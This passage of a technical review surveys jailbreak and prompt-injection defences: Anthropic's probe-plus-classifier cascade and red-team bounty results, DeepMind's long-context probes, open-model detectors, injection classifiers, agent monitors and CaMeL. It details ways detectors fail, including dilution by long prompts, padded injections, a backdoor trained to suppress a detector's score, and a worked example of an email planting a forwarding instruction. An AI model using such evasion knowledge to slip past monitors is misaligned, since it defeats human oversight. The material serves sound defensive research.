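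The solution was to weight the penalties by the probe's own suspicion:

w_t = e^(z̄_t) / (sum of e^(z̄_s) over all scored tokens s)

loss = sum over t of w_t × error_t

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, which is the usual measure for yes-or-no predictions. If a token in the opening has an averaged score of −4 and one in a later, harmful passage has a score of 4, the later token receives about 3,000 times as much weight. The "harmful" label then has almost no effect on how the probe rates the opening, so the probe can correctly rate it as harmless.

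When an exchange is labeled "harmless", the same weighting penalizes false alarms severely, because any passage that wrongly scores 4 receives nearly all the weight. This suits a detector that cuts off a reply at the first flag, since one false alarm is enough to interrupt a harmless conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. A probe that read every layer let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers let through more. The best probe did better than the cascade's low-compute detector and almost as well as the detector built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

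They illustrate the saving with two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 3. They assume the larger one has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A probe on it needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, which is about 21,000 times as many.

The probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Such errors can be concentrated in one subject even when the overall false-alarm rate is low. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the filters on a later model, Claude Fable 5, switch the user to a less capable one.

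The test also gave the probe one advantage. The red-teamers had written their attacks against other detectors, so none of the 7,000 exchanges came from someone trying to fool a probe.

### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the probe makes different mistakes from a separate classifier by comparing how several detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts by how suspicious they were. The probe's ranking agreed less closely with the Haiku-based classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. All the detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. A separate classifier processes the text itself, while the probe reads the protected model's internal activations.

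When Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, fewer attacks got through than with either alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped much less and took more compute. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data they used to report the results, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

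In the final system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2 and the exchange still looks harmful. If the classifier instead gives −5, its strongly negative score outweighs the probe's positive one, and the combined score is −0.6.

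In a month of shadow deployment, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further screening, and the full system flagged 0.05%. With c1 close to zero, the formula gives a total compute of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43. This matches the eightfold reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, an account for general readers, reports about 1% added compute.

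Anthropic has since found another way to reuse the protected model's computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs only a few more tokens. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it is useful for finding misuse for people to investigate.

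On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with the classifier, so an attack that both detectors miss does not lower them. An attacker who has manipulated the model during the conversation might also influence its assessment.

### How people attacked the four systems

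Cunningham and colleagues paid outside red-teamers to attack four systems: the 2025 design with two classifiers, the exchange classifier, the cascade, and the final combination of probe and classifier. The red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The highest reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

To grade a red-teamer's answer, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer the same question. A language model turned the key points of the unprotected model's answers into a checklist, and separate runs of a language model counted how many of those points the red-teamer's answer covered. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

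Anthropic concentrates on such broad attacks because an amateur would need reliable help at many steps. The best red-teamer in 2025 got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Someone with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would complete all ten about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation only as an illustration. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker who gets a poor answer can ask again.

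In the 2025 exercise, the most successful participants mostly exploited faults in the grading rubric. Some collected points with very long answers, and others reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Such answers can score well but be of little use to someone building a weapon. One apparent breakthrough came from a software fault that released up to 128 tokens after the classifier raised a flag. An attacker could have used that fault just as effectively as a weakness in the classifier.

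Some systems received many more queries than others, so Cunningham and colleagues compare high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The table gives the same rates per million queries, each with a 95% Poisson interval. The interval is the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the number of vulnerabilities found, if discoveries are independent.

| System | Found | Queries | Found per million queries | 95% interval | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
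|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 150 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 3.5 |

The counts are too small to rank the systems, and all four are compatible with a true rate of 15 per million. If the final system were as weak as the 2025 design, red-teamers would still find at most one vulnerability about 15% of the time, given the smaller number of queries it received. If they had found four vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries instead, the probability of finding so few would be only 2.5%.

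Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the 2025 design, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to them about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the newer generation is harder to break, but it does not show which of the three is best. The fall in cost is much more certain, because it does not depend on a small number of discovered vulnerabilities.

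The uncertainty is wider than the intervals. The final system received 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on one idea. A single skilled participant can also account for several discoveries. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and raised the rewards for broad attacks. These changes should have made the later tests harder to withstand, which counts in favour of the newer systems but makes the rates less comparable.

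The way Anthropic counted queries may also have affected the rates. It counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using their free access for other purposes. A stricter detector puts more users above that threshold, which increases the number of queries counted and lowers the apparent rate of discovery.

Discovery times are no stronger as evidence. Red-teamers found four attacks on the 2025 design that answered all eight questions at half detail or better, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system went so long before its first discovery, but a system with 13 discoveries has many more chances for one to come early.

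No participant found an attack that got the cascade or the final system to answer all eight questions at half detail. However, a universal jailbreak is defined as needing to succeed on only most of the questions. The vulnerability in the final system yielded answers to at least six, so it is universal by that definition.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's paid participants therefore achieved less than better-equipped attackers did. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not report what those testers found in the final one.

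The figures for all four systems come from Anthropic alone. The company built the detectors, chose the questions, designed the grading and counted the queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 after peer review, but reviewers do not normally repeat the experiments.

A test against a known attack is easier to pass because the developer can train the classifier on examples of it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocked "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. This figure gives little idea of how the classifier would handle a new technique.

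### When the input is very long

Anthropic cut off the exchanges in its probe experiments at 20,000 tokens. Some models accept far longer inputs, including entire codebases. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that length alone can defeat a probe. They trained probes on the internal states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only prompts, not the model's replies.

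The simplest probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a hostile request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and sits among 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the harmless code alone. In the experiment, such a probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

A probe can instead use the highest score from anywhere in the text, so that a hostile passage stands out however much harmless text surrounds it. But a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to contain a passage that misleads the probe. One probe that used maximum scores flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

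Kramár and colleagues selected a design between the two. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, calculates a weighted average at each position that favors informative tokens, and takes the highest result. They compared it with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks disguised by another model missed |
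|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe that uses the highest running average resembles the one Anthropic has in live use, which also keeps a running average and reacts when it rises too far. It caught most attacks in the table, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security. Anthropic's probe was trained differently and covers a different subject, so it may not share this fault. Its published tests used shorter exchanges, so they don't show whether it does.

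Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, still missed more than a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns and more than 40% of those that another model had hidden inside a story. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

DeepMind also built a cascade, with a different rule from Anthropic's. A very low or very high probe score settles the outcome, and Gemini checks the prompt only when the score falls in between. In Anthropic's system, the probe's score can outweigh the classifier's, but the classifier's score counts towards every refusal. DeepMind's rule avoids running Gemini on obvious attacks, but if the probe gives a harmless prompt a very high score, there is no second check to correct the error.

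The error was lowest when the probe passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini. The cascade had a lower error than Gemini alone even at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Gemini on every prompt. However, the error bars of most of these configurations overlap, so Kramár and colleagues advise caution about ranking them. The ranking also depends on how each kind of mistake is weighted. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare in live traffic.

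These results, too, come from the developer of the protected model. Google has deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, but the paper's measurements come from prepared datasets. DeepMind's and Anthropic's error rates don't show which company's detectors are better, because the subjects, attacks and thresholds all differ.

### Independent tests on open models

University researchers cannot read the internal states of Claude or Gemini, but they can study models whose weights are public. Kadali and Papalexakis (*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, 2026) compared how eight such models process jailbreaks and harmless prompts. They reduced the internal states at each layer to 20 underlying patterns and trained a small classifier on them. The classifier reliably separated the two kinds of prompt in all eight models, often from the early layers onward.

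For each prompt, they then used the classifier to find the layers that showed the strongest signs of a jailbreak, and had the model skip them. They tested this on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed, so that any refusals would not be due to that training. Skipping the layers stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact.

With only 100 prompts of each kind, the true blocking rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 86%, and the true rate of damage to harmless prompts from 2% to 13%. A test this small cannot show whether a detector meets the far lower false-alarm rates that a busy service needs. Kadali and Papalexakis also counted garbled output as a successful defence. The jailbreaks in their training and test data trace back to the same public collection, and they did not try computer-optimised attacks against the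 model. The experiment supports Anthropic's and DeepMind's finding that internal states carry a usable signal, but it provides little evidence about determined attackers.

These three groups all needed labelled examples of attacks. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) at Singapore Management University tried to detect attacks without such examples in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector learns what normal processing looks like from 200 harmless prompts and flags anything that departs too far from it.

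It examines the last token of the prompt before the model starts to reply. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it subtracts one list of internal numbers from the next, which shows how the model's representation changes at that step:

δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

The detector compares each number in this list with its usual average and divides the difference by its usual spread. A small shift in a number that usually varies little can therefore count for more than a large shift in one that varies widely. The detector then combines the results from all layers into a single score, accounting for which layers tend to vary together, and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

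On four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the detector flagged 92–100% of jailbreaks from one well-known family of role-play prompts. It flagged 62–100% of milder role-play jailbreaks and computer-optimised attacks. Min and colleagues also trained backdoors into copies of the models. On two of the four, the detector missed fewer than 1% of triggered prompts on average.

They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 13–22% in the jailbreak tests and about 12–16% in the backdoor tests. At 13%, the example service with a million exchanges a day would receive about 130,000 false alarms daily, and fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse about 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the two sets of detection rates are not comparable. The detector also needs harmless examples from the setting where it will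 run, because general prompts did not prepare it for email or questions about code.

Min and colleagues tested one kind of attacker who knew how the detector worked. The attacker trained a backdoor into a model while also training it to keep the detector's score low. Under moderate pressure to keep the score low, the detector stopped all three backdoors tested. Under the strongest pressure, one backdoor succeeded on 76.5% of triggered prompts, and the other two on 16.5% and 4%. A version of the detector that read only one layer did much worse, letting through between 35% and 98.5%. Anthropic's probe had also worked best when it read every layer. An attacker who sends only prompts cannot retrain the model this way, and Min and colleagues left adaptive jailbreaks for future work.

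## Controlled experiments on detecting planted instructions and hijacked agents

A detector can often recognise a request for weapon-making instructions from the conversation alone. Planted instructions are harder to recognise because their wording may be harmless. "Please send the March figures to the auditors" is an ordinary request from a manager to an employee. The same sentence may be an attack if an assistant with access to the company's files reads it in a stranger's email. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it, what the user asked for and what the assistant does next.

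*Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that detectors that judge mainly by wording can miss planted instructions that sound harmless. It tested three publicly available detectors on such instructions placed inside ordinary documents. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (hostile), a detector from the company ProtectAI gave them 0.070, and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 gave them 0.005 and 0.003. A coherent document around the instruction lowered ProtectAI's score, while meaningless filler of the same length raised it. Prompt Guard 2 reacted mostly to how harmful the instruction sounded, so its scores stayed near zero whatever text surrounded it.

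### What each kind of detector examines

The detector that needs the least computation is a text classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples of planted instructions and harmless text. Whenever the assistant opens an email or calls a tool, the classifier checks the returned text before the assistant reads it. Some classifiers cut long text into segments of 512 tokens, score each segment and keep the highest score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the text or stops the task and asks a person. The assistant needs no changes, which is why Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, considers detectors the easiest defence to adopt.

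Liu gave a larger language model the user's request and one tool output, and asked it whether the output contained text meant to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" relative to "no". This method uses the user's request, which the classifier does not receive, but it requires running a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters once for every tool output.

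AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released, uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest tool call pursues a goal the user did not set. The model receives the user's request and the tool calls so far, including each tool's name and the details of the call, such as a recipient's address. It does not receive the emails or web pages that the tools return, so the attacker's text reaches the monitor only if the agent copies it into a call.

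Other monitors examine all the tool calls in a session. Simple ones count how often the agent used each tool and measure how long the tools' outputs were. A recurrent neural network can also use the order of the calls. A mailbox search, a bulk export and a message to a new address may look suspicious together even if each call is normal on its own. But a monitor that scores only finished sessions detects a hijack only after the agent has sent the message.

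### How detection changes with the setting

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several text classifiers on 694 prompts from three public collections, then tested them on 149 other prompts from those collections and on three unfamiliar sets. One classifier used only the frequencies of words and word pairs. Another was DeBERTa, a language model they trained further for this task. A third combined a similar model, RoBERTa, with hand-written rules for detecting attempts to replace earlier instructions or imitate a developer's message.

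The table shows the share of attacks each classifier caught when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. Each figure is an average over three random splits of the training collections.

| Test prompts | Word frequencies | DeBERTa | RoBERTa with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collections as the training data | 27.6% | 74.4% | 56.3% |
| Harmful requests and everyday instructions | 11.1% | 33.7% | 45.6% |
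| Injections and harmless look-alikes | 23.2% | 35.2% | 27.9% |
| Large set of injections and harmless prompts | 3.8% | 9.8% | 11.8% |

The first row uses only 40 harmless prompts in each division, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows none. DeBERTa's result on the look-alikes varied widely between divisions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The drop between the first row and the last is too large for these uncertainties to explain. However, all four sets consist of standalone prompts, so they test detectors on different kinds of chat prompt but not on retrieved documents or tool outputs.

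Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) also used typed attacks in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared five lightweight defences, none of which requires retraining, on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They tested each combination of model and defence against 74 attacks, many of them long prompts that mixed role play with instructions to ignore the rules.

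The most effective defence had a second model review each reply before the user saw it. With this defence, no attack succeeded against two of the six models, and about 9.5% succeeded against Llama 3.2 1B. The least effective defence was filtering the prompt for known phrases and patterns, which let through about 42% of attacks on Llama 3.2 3B. Strengthening the system prompt let through about 39% on the same model. Comparing prompts with a database of known attacks let through 25–30% on the larger models. Generating several replies and choosing by majority vote let through about 13–15% on two of the smaller models.

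Jaiswal and colleagues used harder prompts for these tests than for the undefended models, so comparing the two sets of results does not show how much each defence helped. The rates also do not measure how often a defence would interrupt harmless work. Reviewing the final reply has a further weakness for agents, which may already have sent the mail by then.

Liu tested 15 detectors on text that agents retrieve. Two sources of this text were AgentDojo, the set of simulated offices, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, so the text the tools returned was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the simulated data, repeated the calls and labelled every output that had changed as hostile. A third set, BIPIA, is closer to ordinary document retrieval and contains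 instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

The first three numeric columns show detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column shows the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its default threshold, would have flagged at least one tool output.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
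| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |

PIGuard did best on BIPIA but missed nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Liu traced this to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only in short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on the wording did not help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent simulations, had been trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, though its training data contained none of the attacks that Liu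 searched for.

Liu's study and Akinrele and Gowda's study both tested the ProtectAI detector. It caught 33% of the attacks in the large set of typed prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 0.5% of those in AgentDojo's tool outputs at a stricter rate of 1%. At its default threshold, it wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of ordinary emails, but 30% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in τ-bench.

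The two language-model judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the simulations of agents, fewer than the best small classifiers. On BIPIA, one judge caught 1% of the instructions that change how the assistant answers the user's own question, for instance by asking for the answer in code. Liu's prompt for the judge focused on unwanted actions, and a broader prompt might catch more of these instructions but raise more false alarms. PIGuard caught 93% of instructions to do some unrelated, harmless task, while no other detector or judge caught more than 39%.

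Attacks on web pages can evade text detectors without containing an explicit instruction. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a test for agents that browse the web, includes misleading image captions and altered page elements. On three of its attack sets, text detectors caught between 0% and 8% of the attacks.

All of Liu's attacks came from published collections, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits on how well the detectors would do against an attacker who adapts to them. Liu also set the 1% thresholds on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which favours the detectors. The false-alarm results are more reliable, because they don't depend on the attacker and the detectors ranked similarly in AgentDojo and τ-bench. A company can repeat the false-alarm test with little effort by running candidate detectors on its own assistant's past tool outputs.

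### False alarms on text about instructions

Harmless text, such as a security newsletter or a colleague's warning about a suspicious message, may contain phrases that attackers use. The NotInject test set consists of harmless prompts with one, two or three such trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety filters on it, using 113 prompts for each number of triggers. Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. The rate rose from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and from 0.9% to 2.7% for WildGuard. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, but this means little without a detection rate, because a filter that never flags anything would also flag none.

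Prompts that contain trigger words are an easier test for detectors than real writing about security. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) looked for thresholds that would reduce false alarms while keeping each detector's F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, at 0.95 or higher. On difficult harmless text from outside sources, every type of detector still had a false-alarm rate well above 10%. Training with more harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on the benchmark's curated examples, but most false alarms on outside text remained. The strongest detector assigned high confidence scores to its remaining false alarms, so raising the threshold would not have removed them.

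Retrieved documents can also trigger false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combination of defences gave unnecessary scrutiny to 5.7% of legitimate retrievals. Most of these false alarms came from text such as technical documentation that describes system commands.

Sometimes the layout of a tool's output causes false alarms. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a tool's short confirmation that it had updated a password. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-alarm rate at the default threshold fell from 20% to 6.7%, and its detection rate barely changed. This made PIGuard less disruptive, but it still caught only 3% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

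Activation probes can also learn the wrong cues. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that the usual test for such probes can be passed without reading the model's internal states. A text's length and position in the conversation were enough to rank a hostile example above a harmless one 91–98% of the time. Standard probes also flagged 92–98% of harmless text formatted like an injection.

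Kale and Vishwanath added matched harmless examples to the training data, including the same conversations without the planted instruction. In applications included in the training data, false alarms on harmless look-alikes fell to 3–16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91%. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the detection rate depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

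Min and colleagues checked whether their own detector, which looks for unusual changes between a model's layers, relied on the length shortcut. On BIPIA's emails and programming questions, it flagged every planted instruction written in prose, and length did not explain the result. Planted code was harder to detect among the programming questions, where code is normal, with detection rates ranging from 43% on Llama 3 8B to 100% on the largest model tested. Monitoring slowed the models by less than 0.1%, but the detector still has a high false-alarm rate.

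Running several detectors and acting when any one raises a flag increases false alarms. In *WAInjectBench*, different detectors flagged different harmless texts, so the combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates.

### Monitoring what the agent does

Most planted instructions fail, so a detector that reads incoming mail raises many alerts about attacks that would have done nothing. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public challenge in which people attacked an email assistant. To succeed, an attacker had to get the assistant to retrieve the mail, get past its defences, make it call a tool, and have it send the right content to the right address. Only 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second completed every step. On this data, a detector that always predicted failure would be more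 than 99% accurate but would miss every successful attack.

Experimenters also need to define a hijack carefully. An office assistant routinely sends email, so a sent message is evidence of an attack only if the recipient or the content is wrong. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when every use of the attacker's intended tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the details of each call were checked.

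In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested monitors on recordings of 12,536 synthetic sessions (AgentDrift) and of five commercial models running in AgentDojo. They calculated each monitor's precision assuming that attackers hijack 2% of sessions. They ran AlignmentCheck once with Llama 3.3 70B as the judging model and once with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

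| Monitor and sessions | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and behaviour, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
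| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Even in the best of these results, two in three alerts would be false. The assumed 2% rate of hijacked sessions is probably too high, which makes the monitors look more precise than they would be in practice. If attackers hijacked one session in a thousand, only 0.4% of the first monitor's alerts would be correct. Its results also depend on which harmless sessions the test includes, because it flagged 12% of ordinary ones and 39% of those that resembled attacks.

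The monitors trained on AgentDrift's sessions did no better than chance on AgentDojo. Given one hijacked and one harmless session, they rated the hijacked one as more suspicious 47–52% of the time. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, did so 93% of the time, though that figure may be somewhat too high because Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo.

AgentDrift's sessions contain accidental clues to which ones were attacked. The string "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions used for training and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. A classifier that read all the text ranked attacked sessions above harmless ones almost perfectly on AgentDrift, but was near chance on AgentDojo. Several monitors had also learned to associate shorter tool outputs with attacks. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut detection by the first monitor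 in the table from 77% to 3%, although Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the longer attacks would still fool an agent.

New tools can trigger false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from the recurrent network, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%. A company that often gives its assistant new tools would need a similar precaution or would have to retrain the monitor each time.

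These monitors judged finished sessions. To prevent harm, a monitor has to check each call before the agent carries it out, which makes the user wait. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a two-stage monitor on 10,007 shell commands. A small classifier screened the commands and sent about 43% of them to a language model. With Qwen3.5-2B as the language model, the monitor caught every malicious command and flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, false alarms fell to 0.67%, but the average check took 3.8 times as long.

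An agent often issues many commands in one task. If false alarms are independent, a harmless task with 20 commands has about a 30% chance of at least one interruption at the first false-alarm rate and about a 13% chance at the second. The perfect detection rate is less informative than it looks, because all the malicious commands in *SilentCall* were the same command repeated in different conversations, and they came from a backdoored model rather than from planted text.

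### Detection or restriction by design

Some security researchers conclude that detection should not be the main defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that David C advises defenders to concentrate on reducing the impact of successful attacks, because language models may never reliably separate instructions from other text. A designer who follows this advice assumes that the model will follow some planted instructions and limits what it can do when that happens.

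CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a detailed design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs, but cannot instruct the first. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each call, a policy checks the tool, the details of the call and the labels, then allows or denies the call.

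Suppose a user of the office assistant writes, "Find the price in this morning's mail from our paper supplier and send it to Dana." An attacker has taken over the supplier's account and added a line to the email asking the assistant to forward the last 50 messages to an outside address.

If detection is the only defense, the assistant still reads the mail and may obey instructions planted in it. A classifier screens the mail first, and a monitor compares each tool call with the user's request. A classifier that performed as well as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo would miss 17.8% of such attacks, and a monitor that performed as well as AlignmentCheck with Claude did would miss 11.7%. If their errors were independent, about 2% of attacks would get past both. That is a good result against known attacks, but an attacker who can send thousands of mails needs only one to work. At the monitor's false-alarm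 rate of 3.8%, a company with 2,000 harmless sessions a day would also get 76 false alarms a day.

With CaMeL, the plan has three steps: find the mail, extract the price and send it to Dana. The instruction to forward messages reaches only the second model. Even if that model is completely fooled, the plan has no forwarding step and the interpreter does not add one, so the attack fails without anyone having to recognise it. The attacker might instead get the second model to return an outside address in place of Dana's. The label would then show that the address came from the supplier's mail, and a policy can deny the call.

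*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) gives another reason to favour rules. It tests whether monitors of an agent's internal states can distinguish an agent that has merely read a planted instruction from one that is going to follow it. The monitors gave some warning before the agent acted, but once the harmful tool call was visible, a simple policy on tool calls caught it without them. The advantage of such a policy is smaller in an office, where the same tool sends both legitimate and stolen information.

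The main objection to restriction is that it makes the system less useful. If the user says, "Do whatever Dana asks for in her email," the planning model cannot write a complete plan, because the instructions are in an email it must not read. The company can refuse such requests, ask the user to approve every step, or let the email shape the plan and accept some of the risk that the design was meant to remove. The design also needs exact policies for loosely worded office tasks, and writing them is still an unsolved problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also objects that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python whose features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

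Restriction also doesn't stop attacks that use only actions the user has permitted. If the attacker changes the price in the supplier's mail, CaMeL's plan is still correct, Dana is the right recipient and the price comes from the expected source, so the policy allows the message. AlignmentCheck would probably allow it too, since the user asked to send Dana the price. A classifier might catch the mail if it contained an instruction to report a false price. If the attacker only changed the number, there is no instruction to find, and the company would have to compare the price with earlier invoices.

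Liu recommends using detectors as filters alongside restrictions, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* presents CaMeL as a complement to other defences. Restrictions can also reduce the work of detection. Suppose CaMeL handles 1,800 of the company's 2,000 daily sessions, and only the other 200 let an email's text influence what the assistant does. If the company runs the monitor only on those 200, its false alarms fall from 76 a day to about eight, few enough for an analyst to read each one.

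## From alert to response: what systems do once an attack is detected

An analyst can read eight alerts a day, but a hijacked assistant can send the contents of a mailbox to a stranger in a second or two. Software therefore has to respond first, and its operators have to decide in advance which actions it may take without human approval.

### The range of responses

The table lists nine responses, from the mildest to the most severe, for an assistant that can act on the outside world.

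| Response | Speed needed | Reversible? | Cost of a false alarm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Immediate | Yes | Analyst's time, some loss of privacy | Software |
| Ask the user to confirm | Before the action | Yes | A short interruption | Software |
| Remove the suspect content | Before the model reads it | Yes, if the software keeps a copy | An incomplete answer | Software |
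| Stop the reply | Within a few tokens | Yes, the user can ask again | A lost answer | Software |
| Block the tool call | Before it runs | Usually, unless a deadline passes | A delayed task | Software |
| End the session | Seconds | Partly, since the conversation is lost | The user starts again | Software |
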